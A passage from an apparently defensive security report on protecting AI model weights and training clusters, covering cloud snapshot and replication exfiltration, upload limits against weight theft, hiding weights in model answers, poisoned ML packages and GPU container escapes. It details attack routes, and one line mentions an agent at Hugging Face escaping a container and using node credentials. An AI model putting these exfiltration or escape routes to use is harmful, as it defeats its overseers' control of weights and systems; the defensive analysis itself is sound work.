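| Signs a link to keep access | Additional Cloud Credentials (T1098.001), loosely | Often none |
| Encrypts checkpoints | Data Encrypted for Impact (T1486) | Data events |
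| Deletes checkpoints | Data Destruction (T1485) | Data events |
| Sets a rule that deletes them later | Lifecycle-Triggered Deletion (T1485.001) | Administrative events |
| Alters a model's weights | Stored Data Manipulation (T1565.001) | Data events, plus a trusted hash |

The signed link that an attacker creates as a back door is the poorest fit. Wiz cites a Microsoft report that attackers have used SAS tokens this way. The Additional Cloud Credentials technique covers adding a key or password to a cloud account, which normally creates an administrative event. Signing a link adds nothing to the account, so a detection written for that technique won't catch it. Defenders can only look for the link's use and change the account key after any intrusion that might have exposed it.

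### Choosing controls for checkpoint storage

**Identity-only access.** Microsoft recommends that programs use their own Entra identities wherever possible. On Azure, the best single measure against forgotten links is to make the storage account reject every request that relies on its account key. This disables all account and service SAS links, including unknown ones. On Amazon, a bucket policy can block presigned URLs.

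Some outside partners have no suitable identity, so they will still need links. A separate storage account that contains only the files meant for them limits the damage from a mistake. In the Microsoft case, a separate account would have kept the private data out of reach, although strangers could still have altered the public models.

Short expiry times on shared links, like those on tokens, help mainly when somebody finds the link later, for example in a notebook, a proxy log or a code repository. Microsoft recommends that a SAS last no more than an hour, and AWS gives an example policy that rejects presigned URLs more than 15 minutes old. AWS checks the expiry time only when a download starts, so someone who requests a huge file just before the deadline can still get all of it.

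Azure customers also need to check whether their expiry policy blocks links that last too long. Microsoft's *Configure an expiration policy for shared access signatures* explains that the default setting allows these links and logs the violation only if the customer has turned on logging. Administrators have to choose "Block" to stop them. Blocking doesn't apply to service SAS links with a stored access policy, so a team that uses those policies to make links easy to cancel has to check the expiry dates itself.

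**Network limits.** A bucket policy that accepts requests only from the cluster's network also applies to signed links. In an example from AWS, a container signs a link and a person opens it on a home computer. AWS checks the home computer's address, so the policy blocks the download. The policy doesn't stop an intruder inside the cluster from using a signed link or stolen credentials, and copies made within the cloud need separate rules.

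Azure can limit a shared link to certain IP addresses, but this doesn't suit most training clusters. Microsoft warns that requests from the same region as the storage use private addresses and fail if the link is limited to a public one. Developers normally keep GPUs and checkpoints in the same region, so they should limit addresses in the storage account's network settings instead.

**Immutability.** All three clouds let a customer lock an object against deletion and overwriting for a set period. The strictest settings bind even the customer's administrators. In an attack like Codefinger's, a lock would preserve a readable version of each file, because the encrypted copy would be saved as a separate version.

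Locking all the hourly 14 TB checkpoints from 60 days would take about 20,000 TB and cost more than $400,000 a month at Amazon's standard storage rates. Locking one checkpoint a day, each for a week, takes 98 TB and costs about $2,200 a month. The developer could then lose at most about a day of training to an attack on the bucket, if someone notices the attack within a week.

A lock doesn't stop anyone from reading the weights. It also doesn't stop a job from loading a newer version that an attacker has added, so the job should request a specific version and check its hash before it resumes.

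## Copying data inside the cloud

An intruder on a GPU node can instruct the object store to copy a checkpoint into another customer's bucket. A bucket policy that accepts requests only from the cluster's network does not prevent this, because the request comes from an approved address and the policy does not check where the data goes. The checkpoint travels over the provider's own network without passing through the node.

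An attacker can copy data inside the cloud by instructing the provider to move it or share it with another account. The data never crosses the victim's network, so a firewall or traffic meter there records at most a short request. The attacker needs only an account with the same provider to receive the data.

### Snapshots, object copies and replication rules

A snapshot is a copy of a disk at one moment. On Amazon's cloud, the owner can share a snapshot of a disk of any size with one permission change, which adds another account's number to the list of accounts that may use it. AWS explains that the recipient can then create disks from the snapshot without changing the original.

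A shared snapshot also bypasses the login and file permissions of the machine it came from, because the recipient can create a disk from it and attach that disk to a machine where they have root access. A server that runs a model for testing may have all the model's weights on its disk. A Slurm controller's disk has the cluster's shared key.

An attacker can copy objects to their own bucket in two ways. They can change the victim's bucket policy to let an outside account read it, which is logged as an administrative event. Or they can use a stolen job role to write the copy into a bucket set up to accept it. The second method changes nothing in the victim's settings, so the copy is recorded only in the log of object reads and writes, which is off by default. It works only if the job's role may write to buckets in other accounts, and engineers can prevent this by naming the permitted buckets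 in the role.

Companies often back up data with a replication rule, which tells the object store to copy every new object to a second bucket, possibly in another account. An attacker who adds one during a training run receives each later checkpoint, even after losing access to the cluster. Responders should revoke credentials and also check replication rules.

Machine images and database backups work much like snapshots. They are less likely to contain weights, but a node's image may include secrets, and a database backup may hold user accounts or experiment records. The table uses Amazon's event names.

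| Form | Permission the attacker needs | Event in the default log | What a customer-held key prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a disk snapshot | Change the snapshot's permissions, and create a snapshot if none exists | ModifySnapshotAttribute | Use by an account without access to the key |
| Copying an object | Read the object and write to the destination | PutBucketPolicy if the attacker opens the bucket, otherwise none for the copy | Copying by an outside account, but not by the job's role |
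| Adding a replication rule | Change the bucket's replication settings and assign a role to the rule | PutBucketReplication | Replication, unless the rule and its role cover the key |
| Sharing a machine image | Change the image's permissions | ModifyImageAttribute | Starting a machine from it without the key |
| Sharing a database backup | Change the backup's permissions | ModifyDBSnapshotAttribute | Restoring it without the key |

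### What encryption adds

A customer-held key is an encryption key stored in the provider's key service, and the customer decides who may use it. AWS's *Share the KMS key used to encrypt a shared Amazon EBS snapshot* lists six permissions that the receiving account needs on the key, including permission to decrypt. An attacker therefore has to change the key's permissions as well as the snapshot's, and the log records both changes. If different people administer keys and disks, one stolen administrator account may not be enough. AWS requires a similar change to the key's policy before a customer can share an encrypted machine image.

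AWS doesn't allow customers to share snapshots encrypted with its default key, and tells those who run into this restriction to use a customer-managed key instead. An attacker with permission to copy snapshots and create keys can do the same, by copying the snapshot under a new customer-managed key and sharing the copy. The default key therefore adds only one step for the attacker and one more event for the defender to detect.

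Encryption does little against an intruder inside the training job. The job's role must be able to decrypt checkpoints to resume training, so the intruder can use that role to read a checkpoint and store a copy under a different key.

The key helps with detection because CloudTrail records its use by default, including the identity that used it. This partly makes up for the missing log of reads. But many customers save money by letting the object store reuse a key for a while, which produces fewer events, and those events identify only the bucket.

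### Proposals to limit outbound bandwidth

Model weights are much larger than most secrets, so several developers and analysts have proposed limiting outbound bandwidth to make stealing them slow enough to detect. Copying 2 TB takes 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and 40 seconds at 400 gigabits per second. If the developer limits traffic out of the cluster to 6 megabits per second, the same copy takes about a month, which gives the security team that long to notice it.

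Ryan Greenblatt set out the idea in 2024 in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. The upload limit has to leave room for the answers that a model in public use sends out. Greenblatt proposes compressing these answers with a weaker model that the developer could accept losing. Copies of the weaker model run inside and outside the protected data centre and predict each next token (a word or part of a word). The protected data centre then sends only the information needed to correct the predictions.

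A common rule of thumb is to train a model on 20 tokens per parameter, or 20 trillion tokens for a trillion-parameter model. Suppose the model also generates 20 trillion tokens in use. At 2 bytes each, the generated tokens take up 40 TB, twenty times the size of the weights. Greenblatt's optimistic figure for compressed answers is 0.1 bits per token, which would reduce this to 0.25 TB. A limit on total outgoing data set just above that would prevent a full copy of the weights from ever leaving.

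The number of tokens is the weakest part of this calculation. Redwood Research thinks a developer's best model might generate ten or even a hundred times as many tokens as it trained on. If it generated a hundred times as many, the compressed answers would come to 25 TB. Greenblatt, who isn't a security expert, gave the proposal about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to enter the building and about a 60% chance of being a useful line of defence.

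Brown and Mazeika, in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, found that an attacker could compress weights by up to 16 times with little loss of quality. With 16-fold compression, the month-long copy would take about two days. Developers should therefore base the limit on the size of the smallest useful copy of the model rather than the size of the original file.

A thief who shares the connection with real customers can't use all of it, because the customers' requests would start to fail. The thief could instead hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) introduces two ways to estimate the probability that the claimed model produced each token without tampering. These estimates put an upper bound on how much information even a skilled attacker could hide.

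In May 2025, Anthropic reported that it had put preliminary, experimental limits on data leaving the systems that hold its models' weights. It hoped to eventually lower the limits enough that stealing weights unnoticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise compromised its systems. An early benefit was that engineers had to find out which data was leaving and why. Anthropic also thought it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

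*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) goes further, and is meant for AI systems that have to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable attackers. It requires the weights to be kept in isolated enclaves, each within one facility, with hardware that caps the outbound rate. It doesn't specify the exact rate, which depends on the model's size and the expected attacker. Larger transfers between enclaves have to go on encrypted physical media. The standard also applies SC-7(10), the control against data theft that NIST's baselines omit.

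### Why the limit fails in a cloud

Redwood Research assumes a building where people and cables share a single entrance and several independent monitors watch the cables that can carry data out. Rinberg, who has since worked on the idea, also describes it as starting from a single wire. A customer renting a cluster doesn't control any such wire. The customer can limit traffic between its machines and the internet, but a shared snapshot doesn't pass through those machines.

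Training also needs a fast route to the object store. Copying a 14 TB checkpoint to the store every hour takes an average of 31 gigabits per second, about five thousand times the 6-megabit-per-second limit, so the developer has to exempt this traffic. Once a checkpoint is in the object store, an attacker can have the provider copy it elsewhere.

For the limit to hold, the developer has to treat the object store and the disks as part of the protected area. That takes at least these additions:

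- The cluster's private connection to the object store should reach only the company's own buckets.
- Neither the job's role nor ordinary administrators should be able to share snapshots, change bucket policies or add replication rules.
- An organisation-wide policy should block copies to outside accounts, in case someone grants one of those permissions by mistake.

The job can also encrypt each checkpoint before it leaves the cluster, so that an in-cloud copy is unreadable without the key. However, an intruder in the job could take the key from memory, send it out through the bandwidth-limited connection and have the provider copy the encrypted file. A typical key is 32 bytes long, too small for any practical bandwidth limit to stop. Using a new key for each checkpoint limits the loss, but the other controls are still needed.

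### Documented thefts

The clearest public case is in a US indictment from July 2018. It alleges that in September 2016 officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, got into computers that the Democratic National Committee rented from a cloud provider, made snapshots with the provider's own tools, and moved them to accounts they had opened with the same provider. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense cites this indictment as the source for ATT&CK's statement that attackers have stolen cloud backups.

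Microsoft published a longer account in August 2025 of an attack by Storm-0501, a group that extorts money from its victims. The victim was a large company whose subsidiaries had separate office networks and Azure tenants (separate customer environments in Microsoft's cloud). Only one tenant had Microsoft's endpoint monitoring. The attackers already controlled one office network when the account begins:

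1. They took over a server that copies staff accounts from the office network to the cloud. They tried to sign in as several privileged users, but multi-factor authentication and access rules stopped them.
2. They moved to a second such server, connected to a different tenant. There they found a software account with the highest administrative role, Global Administrator, and no second factor registered.
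3. They reset the account's office password, which the server then copied to the cloud. They signed in and registered a second factor of their own. One rule still required an approved device, so they tried machines on the network until one worked.
4. They added a trusted domain of their own, with which they could forge logins for almost any user.
5. They used the Global Administrator role to make themselves owner of every Azure subscription. They then opened storage accounts to the internet, fetched the access keys and copied out the data with AzCopy, Microsoft's transfer tool.
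6. They deleted the originals and the backups, and demanded a ransom through Microsoft Teams from an employee's account.

Microsoft doesn't say whether the attackers' storage was in Azure. Either way, an outbound limit on the victim's network would have done little to stop the copying, because once the storage accounts were open to the internet, the attackers could fetch the files directly from Microsoft's servers.

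Resource locks and immutability policies blocked some of the deletions, so the attackers removed several of these protections and continued deleting. Azure administrators can delete an immutability policy until someone locks it, so an AI developer that relies on one to protect its final weights should check that it is locked. The attackers tried to encrypt what remained and then deleted the encryption key, but Azure keeps deleted keys recoverable for 90 days by default.

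AWS incident responders catalogue techniques they have seen in customers' accounts. One entry, *Modify Cloud Compute Infrastructure*, describes creating a snapshot as a way to steal a disk's contents, but gives no individual cases. No newer public report seems to describe anyone stealing model weights this way. Investigators can't rule out a shared snapshot using network records like those that ruled out bulk copying at Hugging Face, so they also need the control plane's log.

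### The ATT&CK entries

MITRE's *Transfer Data to Cloud Account* (2019), technique T1537, fits in-cloud copying well because it covers transfers to another account on the same service. It warns that defenders who monitor traffic leaving the cloud may miss these transfers. The tactic split of April 2026 did not affect Exfiltration, the tactic that includes this technique.

The number of groups listed under T1537 is a poor measure of how often attackers copy data within one cloud. Two of the three groups, INC Ransom and RedCurl, uploaded files to Mega, an outside storage service, and the destination used by the third, Storm-0501, is unknown.

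MITRE now lists Create Snapshot (T1578.001) under Defense Impairment instead of Defense Evasion, reasoning that a snapshot can get an attacker around restrictions on the original machine. But an attacker who takes a snapshot to steal it hasn't disabled any defence, and a team that reviews only Collection and Exfiltration will overlook the step. The AWS catalogue has no Exfiltration column and lists snapshots under Defense Evasion and Impact.

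MITRE's *Cross-Platform Detection of Data Transfer to Cloud Account* (2025) lists the events for creating, copying and sharing snapshots and for changing a bucket policy. It leaves out replication rules and the sharing of machine images and database backups. Splunk's *AWS AMI Attribute Modification for Exfiltration* covers the sharing of machine images. MITRE also suggests looking for large transfers in network flow logs, but this won't help detect a shared snapshot.

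To detect the Create Snapshot technique, MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Modify Cloud Compute Infrastructure* (2025) recommends linking a snapshot's creation to its later use on an unexpected machine. If the attacker uses the snapshot in their own account, the victim's ordinary log won't show that machine. But Amazon logs separate events in the owner's account when a recipient copies a shared snapshot and when they create a disk from it.

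These alerts should produce few false alarms on a training cluster, because legitimate sharing with a new account is rare. They also have to be fast, because withdrawing permission doesn't delete a copy that the recipient has already made. It is therefore worth having software reverse any share with an unlisted account immediately, before anyone investigates it.

### Organisation-wide sharing policies

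Large customers usually divide their cloud into many accounts under one organisation. An administrator can set policies for the whole organisation that override what individual accounts allow. AWS recommends service control policies, which limit what the customer's own users and roles can do. Such a policy could allow only one release role to share snapshots, and stop all roles from writing to buckets outside the organisation.

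A service control policy limits only the company's own roles, so if an attacker opens a bucket to their own outside account, the policy doesn't stop that account from copying the data. Amazon's resource control policies limit what anyone, including an outsider, can do to the company's resources. They cover buckets and customer-held keys but not every service. A resource control policy on keys can make an encrypted snapshot useless to an outsider even if someone has shared both the snapshot and its key.

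Google's equivalent, VPC Service Controls, sets a perimeter around a group of projects and blocks copying across it. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1537 Transfer Data to Cloud Account Mappings* lists it as a control for this technique.

All these policies have exceptions, which an attacker may be able to use:

- Amazon's service control policies don't apply to the management account, which runs the organisation, or to some roles that Amazon's own services use.
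- AWS lets customers block public sharing of snapshots with one setting, but that setting still allows sharing with a named account.
- Backup companies, auditors and partners may need data, so administrators add their accounts to the permitted list. An attacker who takes over a listed account can receive copies too.

A developer can reduce the last risk by keeping checkpoints in accounts whose policy has no exceptions for outside parties, and by moving anything meant for partners to a different account before sharing it.

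### An attacker who controls the policies

An account that leaves its organisation is no longer bound by the organisation's policies. Amazon's incident responders have seen attackers remove accounts this way, and the AWS catalogue has entries for leaving an organisation and for inviting accounts into an unknown one. ATT&CK classifies these changes as Modify Cloud Resource Hierarchy (T1666), also under Defense Impairment. A service control policy can prevent member accounts from leaving, and every training account should have that rule.

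A policy can't stop an attacker who has permission to change it. Storm-0501 went from one neglected software account to ownership of every subscription, which let it delete many of the protections in its way. Microsoft recommends keeping the most privileged accounts only in the cloud, with no connection to the office network, and registering a second factor for each in advance. Either measure would have blocked the route the group took.

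The management account should run no training jobs and have very few users. Anthropic requires a second person to approve each employee's temporary access to weights, and the same rule suits changes to sharing policies. Alerts about policy changes should go to a system that the policy administrators don't control, since an attacker with their access could switch off any alert inside the organisation.

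Keeping the checkpoint key outside the organisation, for example in the company's own hardware module, gives some protection even if an attacker controls the management account. The attacker could share every snapshot and bucket, but could not give an outside account permission to use the key. To read the checkpoints, they would still have to get into a running job or the module. They could, however, still read anything they had already copied and encrypted with their own key.

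## Container images in the training pipeline

An attacker who changes the container image that a training job starts from can get inside the job without stealing a login. Programs in the image have the job's permissions as soon as the container starts. All the job's nodes normally start from the same image, so a single change can reach thousands of GPUs.

### Four attacks that involve an image

Security reports use "malicious image" loosely, for attacks that call for different defences.

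| Attack | Closest ATT&CK entry | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher runs a harmful image from a public registry | Malicious Image (T1204.003) | A download from an unfamiliar registry, followed by odd programs or connections |
| An intruder alters an image in the company's own registry | Implant Internal Image (T1525) | The registry's log of who uploaded each version |
| An honest build installs a poisoned package | Compromise Software Dependencies and Development Tools (T1195.001) | Process and network records from the build machine |
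| An image attacks the node that starts it | Escape to Host (T1611) | Process records on the node |

Researchers routinely download unfamiliar images, so a download alone doesn't justify an alert. MITRE's *User Execution* (2021) recommends linking the download to what the same image does shortly after it starts, such as running a download tool or contacting an address that similar jobs never use.

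MITRE's *Detection Strategy for T1525* (2025) treats uploads by an unrecognised user as a sign of altered internal images. This works best if only the build service is allowed to upload, because any upload by a person is then suspicious. MITRE's *Implant Internal Image* (2019) mentions a tool for planting backdoors in images but lists no attacker who has used the technique. There is therefore little evidence that attackers use it, although few victims may have looked.

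Poisoned packages are the best documented of the four attacks, but a team that filters ATT&CK to Containers will miss them in its mapping. MITRE lists the technique that covers them, *Supply Chain Compromise*, under Linux, Windows and macOS, not Containers.

Analysts also disagree about which safeguard counters which technique. In *Your ATs to Ts*, Hamer, Bowen and colleagues (2025) used four methods to match ATT&CK techniques to software supply chain security tasks. The methods agreed only slightly, and just 251 of 4,458 possible matches had support from at least three methods.

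### From base layer to GPU node

An image is a stack of layers, each of which adds files or changes those in the layers below. The base layer usually contains a small Linux system. Developers often start from a ready-made image that also has NVIDIA's libraries and PyTorch, a widely used training framework, and then add their own code.

| Stage | How the contents can change | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
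| Base image | The publisher releases a new version, or an attacker takes over the publisher's account | The publisher |
| Build | The package manager fetches a newer package, or an intruder alters the build machine | The team that runs the build service |
| Registry | Someone with upload rights replaces the image | The registry's administrator, if anyone reads the upload log |
| Scheduler | A user names a different image in the job request | The cluster's administrator |
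| Distribution | A faulty or hostile cache supplies different files | The node's container software |
| GPU node | An intruder with root edits the unpacked files, or the job installs more packages as it starts | Often nobody, unless the node has file monitoring |

If 2,000 nodes each download a 20 GB image, the registry has to send 40 TB. Large clusters therefore use caches or let nodes pass layers to one another. The container software compares each downloaded layer with its expected hash, which reduces the risk of accepting a layer altered by a cache or another node. It doesn't normally check the files again after unpacking them.

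The build stage is hard to monitor because a build legitimately downloads new programs and runs them immediately. MITRE recommends watching for connections to unfamiliar registries or domains. Restricting build machines to an approved list of sites blocks those connections and makes the attempts easier to notice. In its November 2026 revision, MITRE also added attacks on the instruction files that AI coding agents load. These files are plain text, so scanners that look for harmful code may not flag them.

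### Tags and digests

A tag is a readable name for an image, such as "trainer:stable". Whoever controls the registry can point the tag at a different image at any time, so a job that requests it gets whatever image it points to at that moment. A digest is a hash computed from the list of the image's layers and settings, so changing one byte in any layer changes the digest. A job that requests a digest gets exactly that image or an error.

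Build instructions can also name the base image by tag. The next routine build then includes any change to the base image, and so does every later job that uses the newly built image. MITRE warns that a malicious change gives an intruder lasting access if the company's tools always fetch the latest image. To remove the intruder, the company has to replace the bad base image and rebuild every image built on it, because each one contains a copy of the bad layer.

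A Kubernetes default makes tags riskier in a long training run. For most tags, a node that already has a copy of the image uses it without checking the registry. If an attacker points the tag to an altered image and a GPU node later fails, the replacement node downloads the altered image while the others keep the original. The attacker may need only that one node, because it has the same service account as the others and its gradients go into the total that updates the whole model.

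A pipeline that references images by digest no longer picks up security fixes automatically. A common compromise is to have software propose each new digest and a person approve it.

### Poisoned machine-learning packages

Recording an image's digest doesn't help if the image was already harmful. Most Python software comes from PyPI, a public index where anyone can publish, and attackers have repeatedly used it to reach machine-learning developers.

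| Package | Date | Reach | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's nightly test version, through its dependency torchtriton | 25–30 December 2022 | Over 2,300 downloads of the false dependency | Copied SSH keys, system details and files from the home directory |
| Ultralytics, for image recognition | 4–7 December 2024 | Four releases of a package with some 60 million downloads in total | Cryptocurrency miner |
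| "deepseeek" and "deepseekai", posing as DeepSeek software | 29 January 2025 | 222 downloads | Stole settings that often include cloud keys |
| LiteLLM, which connects programs to language models | 24 March 2026 | Two releases, available for about three hours | Credential theft |
| PyTorch Lightning, a training framework | 30 April 2026 | Two releases | Credential theft, and infection of other packages |

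In the attack on PyTorch, the attacker registered the name torchtriton on PyPI. PyTorch kept the real package in its own index, but the installer gave priority to PyPI's copy. A company with private packages faces the same danger unless it configures its installers to use only an internal index.

In a statement relayed by METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, LiteLLM's maintainers blame the attack on Trivy, a security scanner that their build system ran to look for known flaws. Security Affairs' *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* quotes a report that traces the campaign to a token stolen from Trivy's developers on 28 February. The developers' cleanup was incomplete, and three weeks later TeamPCP used the remaining access to spread through five software distribution systems in five days. A build system should run scanning and publishing separately,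 because a scanner needs to read the code but doesn't need the credentials that publish it.

Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON* puts LiteLLM's normal traffic at about 3.4 million downloads a day. At that rate, there would have been roughly 390,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 46 minutes between the second malicious release and PyPI's quarantine, but many would have been of older versions. According to Integrity360, researchers noticed the malware after 56 minutes, and only because a mistake in it crashed their system. The attackers then flooded the public discussion with spam and used a maintainer's account to close it.

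Coopersmith (2026), in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, warned a widely read security mailing list about eight hours after the packages were quarantined. A company's automated build that morning could have put a compromised image on its cluster well before the warning. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were not affected because its build instructions named exact package versions.

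PyTorch Lightning is more central to a training cluster, since developers use it to write the training job itself. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* reports that attackers took over the publisher's account, but in OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026) the maintainers at first gave no root cause. The malware also published infected versions of packages, much as the Shai-Hulud worm had done in 2025 on npm, the JavaScript package index. If it runs on a build machine that can publish a company's internal packages, it could infect those too.

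People discovered all five attacks within a week, so a company that installed only packages at least a week old would have avoided them. The rule needs an exception for urgent security fixes, and it wouldn't stop attacks that stay hidden for longer, such as the malicious SolarWinds updates, which went unnoticed for months. MITRE recommends pinning packages to specific versions and keeping an internal repository of approved packages. If the company also records each package's expected hash, the installer will reject a different file with the same version number.

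### Malware and secrets in public images

In 2022, Sysdig examined about 250,000 Linux images on Docker Hub, the largest public registry, and classed 1,652 (0.7%) as malicious. Cryptocurrency miners were the largest group. The software company JFrog reported in 2024 that nearly 20% of Docker Hub's repositories were malicious. Those repositories contained no images, only web pages that led visitors to malware or scams, so the figure is of little use for judging the danger of running an image.

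Leaked secrets seem to be more common than malware. *Secrets Revealed in Container Images* (Dahlmanns, Sander and colleagues, 2023) found secrets in 8.5% of 337,171 images from Docker Hub and about 8,000 private registries. These secrets included 52,107 private keys. In late 2025 the security company Flare found more than 10,000 Docker Hub images with exposed secrets, including almost 4,000 keys for AI services.

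These leaks happen partly because images are built in layers. If a developer copies a key into an image and deletes it in a later step, the file is still in the earlier layer, and anyone with the image can extract it. Build tools can instead make a secret available to a single step without saving it in the image.

### Escape through NVIDIA's container software

A container can't normally use the node's GPUs, so the NVIDIA Container Toolkit adds device files and driver libraries to each container as it starts. Some of the toolkit's programs run as root on the node while handling files and settings from the image. A bug in how they handle this input can let whoever made the image take control of the node before the job's own code runs.

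Researchers have found several such mistakes.

| Flaw | Public since | Severity (out of 10) | Toolkit versions affected | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | 9.0 | Up to 1.16.1 | 1.16.2, but incompletely |
| CVE-2025-23266 | July 2025 | 9.0 | Up to 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | July 2026 | 8.5 | Up to 1.19.0 | 1.19.1 |

Wiz found the 2024 flaw after noticing that AI service providers often run different customers' containers on the same GPU. Anyone allowed to start a container could use the flaw to take over the node, and might then reach data and secrets elsewhere in the cluster. In *NVIDIAScape*, Wiz warns that a malicious customer could use the 2025 flaw to steal or alter the models of everyone on the same hardware. Wiz had earlier used similar escapes to reach customer data at Replicate and DigitalOcean, two companies that run AI workloads for others.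 An attacker who escapes a container can also use the node's cloud credentials, as the agent did at Hugging Face.

Wiz estimated that the 2024 flaw affected over 35% of cloud environments and, according to The Hacker News (2025), that the 2025 flaw affected 37%. Both figures measure exposure rather than attacks. The flaws are dangerous when an environment runs images from untrusted sources, and the figures don't show how many environments did. Attackers can exploit the flaws even on a node that isn't reachable from the internet, because the attack arrives inside the image.

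There is little sign that criminals have used these flaws. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23266* includes a CISA assessment from 18 July 2025 that recorded no exploitation, but Wiz had published its account only the day before.

Trend Micro found that NVIDIA's 2024 patch left systems open to container escape, and NVIDIA later fixed the remaining problem, tracked as CVE-2025-23359. Sites that attached GPUs through the Container Device Interface avoided the 2024 flaw, but the 2025 flaw affected that method too in toolkit versions before 1.17.5.

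Many Kubernetes clusters install the toolkit through NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which has its own version numbers. Wiz lists version 25.3.1 of the operator as vulnerable to the 2025 flaw, while The Hacker News lists it as the fix. Administrators should therefore check the toolkit version on each node.

For the 2025 flaw, NVIDIA also offered a setting that switched off the faulty step. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists no acceptable workaround for the 2026 flaw, so sites had to update. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) lists the GPU Operator as affected up to version 26.3.1. AWS's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) dates the fix for Amazon Linux 2023 to 20 July, 19 days after the flaw became public. The toolkit runs when a container starts, so operators should be able to update it without stopping a training run. Jobs that started before the update need a separate check, because a malicious image could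 already have taken over their nodes.

ATT&CK's advice on container escapes doesn't fit these flaws well. The attackers and tools in MITRE's *Escape to Host* (2021) mostly abuse careless settings, such as privileged containers or access to the node's files. MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Escape to Host* (2025) looks for those settings and for unusual system calls from inside a container. But an image that exploits the toolkit can run in an ordinary pod, and its first harmful action happens in a trusted program on the node. A defender can instead alert when one of the toolkit's programs starts a process that isn't on a short list of expected ones.

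Patching NVIDIA's software doesn't prevent every container escape, because containers also share the node's kernel. The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026) reported in September that a kernel flaw had public exploit code but no patch yet for Ubuntu 26.04. Attackers also use older flaws. iThome's *容器逃逸*, a Taiwanese news page on container escapes, reported in June 2026 that attackers were exploiting a kernel flaw from 2022. The security company Kaspersky had already connected that flaw to a supply-chain campaign, so some attackers may be combining poisoned software with kernel exploits.

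Wiz recommends assuming that a container will fail as a security barrier and adding a stronger one, such as a virtual machine with its own kernel. The cheapest way to do this on a training cluster is to give each customer whole nodes. A company that trains only its own models can similarly run unfamiliar images on nodes that never hold valuable weights.

### What a signature proves

A developer or build service signs an image by signing its digest with a private key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key approved exactly those contents. MITRE recommends signing as a defense against both harmful public images and altered internal ones. Its example, Docker Content Trust, was never widely used. Docker began retiring it in 2025, when fewer than 0.05% of Docker Hub downloads used it, and newer tools such as Sigstore have replaced it.

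Signing images has no effect unless something refuses unsigned ones, which an admission controller can do in Kubernetes. The controller should also replace any tag with the digest it has just checked, because an attacker could otherwise point the tag at a different image between the check and the download.

Admission rules don't apply to static pods, which start from a file on the node, and administrators often exempt system namespaces so that the cluster can repair itself. The operator also has to decide whether the cluster accepts unchecked images when the checking service is down. If it does, an attacker can disable the check by crashing the service. If it doesn't, a failed training job can't restart, and its GPUs sit idle. An AI developer should set the cluster to refuse unchecked images during an outage and run several copies of the service so that outages are rare.

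Signing also doesn't show that an image is safe. If a build installs a poisoned package, the build service signs the result like any other. An old image with a vulnerable library keeps its valid signature, so a rule that accepts any signed image lets an attacker deploy the old image and exploit the library. The signature covers only what was in the image when it was signed. Many training jobs install packages when they start or load code from shared storage, and image checks don't cover those files.

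### Provenance records and rebuilding from source

A provenance record is a signed statement from the build service about which source code and build steps produced an image. An admission rule can require a record showing that the company's own service built the image from the company's repository. This protects better than a signature alone against an intruder who has stolen a developer's signing key, because the intruder can't produce the record without getting into the build service.

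A rule requiring provenance records would have blocked only the last two of the four malicious Ultralytics releases. The attackers got into the project's automated build, so the first two releases had valid records that named the real repository. The last two had no records because the attackers uploaded them directly with a stolen token. The records on the first two did help investigators, who could see that the cryptocurrency miner was absent from the source code and must have been added during the build.

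Rebuilding from source can remove malware that someone added to a finished package, but only if the build machine is clean. After the first malicious Ultralytics release, the maintainers published a replacement from the same build system, and it also contained the cryptocurrency miner. To detect a compromised build machine, a developer can build the same source on two independent systems and compare the hashes. The hashes match only if the build is reproducible, and making a large training image reproducible takes considerable work. NVIDIA also distributes many of its libraries only as compiled binaries, so customers can't rebuild them.

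For most developers, a list of every package in every image is a better first step. When news of the LiteLLM 1.82.8 compromise arrived, a team with such a list could find the affected images in minutes. Without one, a team had to search each image before it could tell which running jobs were leaking credentials.

### Images on Slurm clusters

On a Slurm cluster, users usually bring their own images and start them with tools designed for shared machines. Apptainer, formerly called Singularity, stores an image as a single file. Enroot, from NVIDIA, unpacks an image into an ordinary directory, and its companion plug-in, Pyxis, lets users specify the image when they submit a job.

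Apptainer and Enroot can both run a container under the user's own account, with no service running as root. Code that escapes the container can then do only what that user could already do, unless it also exploits the kernel or a privileged helper that the site has installed. Apptainer normally attaches GPU libraries without the NVIDIA toolkit, and Enroot runs NVIDIA's helper as the user, so the toolkit flaws should be much less serious on clusters that run containers this way.

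A malicious image may not need to escape its container to do harm, though. The Slurm tools protect the node from the image better than they protect the user. By default, Apptainer gives the container access to the user's home directory, where researchers may keep SSH keys and cloud keys. In Kubernetes, a container can access only the storage listed in its pod's specification.

Slurm also has no built-in equivalent of an admission controller for images. Apptainer can check signatures, and administrators can restrict which signers it accepts. But where ordinary users may create containers, they can run their own copy of Apptainer without those restrictions. They could also run the same programs without a container. Image rules on these clusters therefore help prevent mistakes but don't stop a hostile user.

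MITRE's detections for altered images rely on logs from Docker and its registry. Apptainer and Enroot have no such service, so they don't produce those logs. Operators can partly make up for this by having the job's start-up script record the image's hash with the job number.

An AI developer can still get most of the benefit of admission rules under Slurm by separating production training from research jobs. Production training can run under a dedicated account that only the release system can use, with images from a directory that researchers can read but not change. Researchers can keep bringing their own images, as long as their accounts have no access to the production checkpoints.

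## Detectability: what the high-speed fabric does not record

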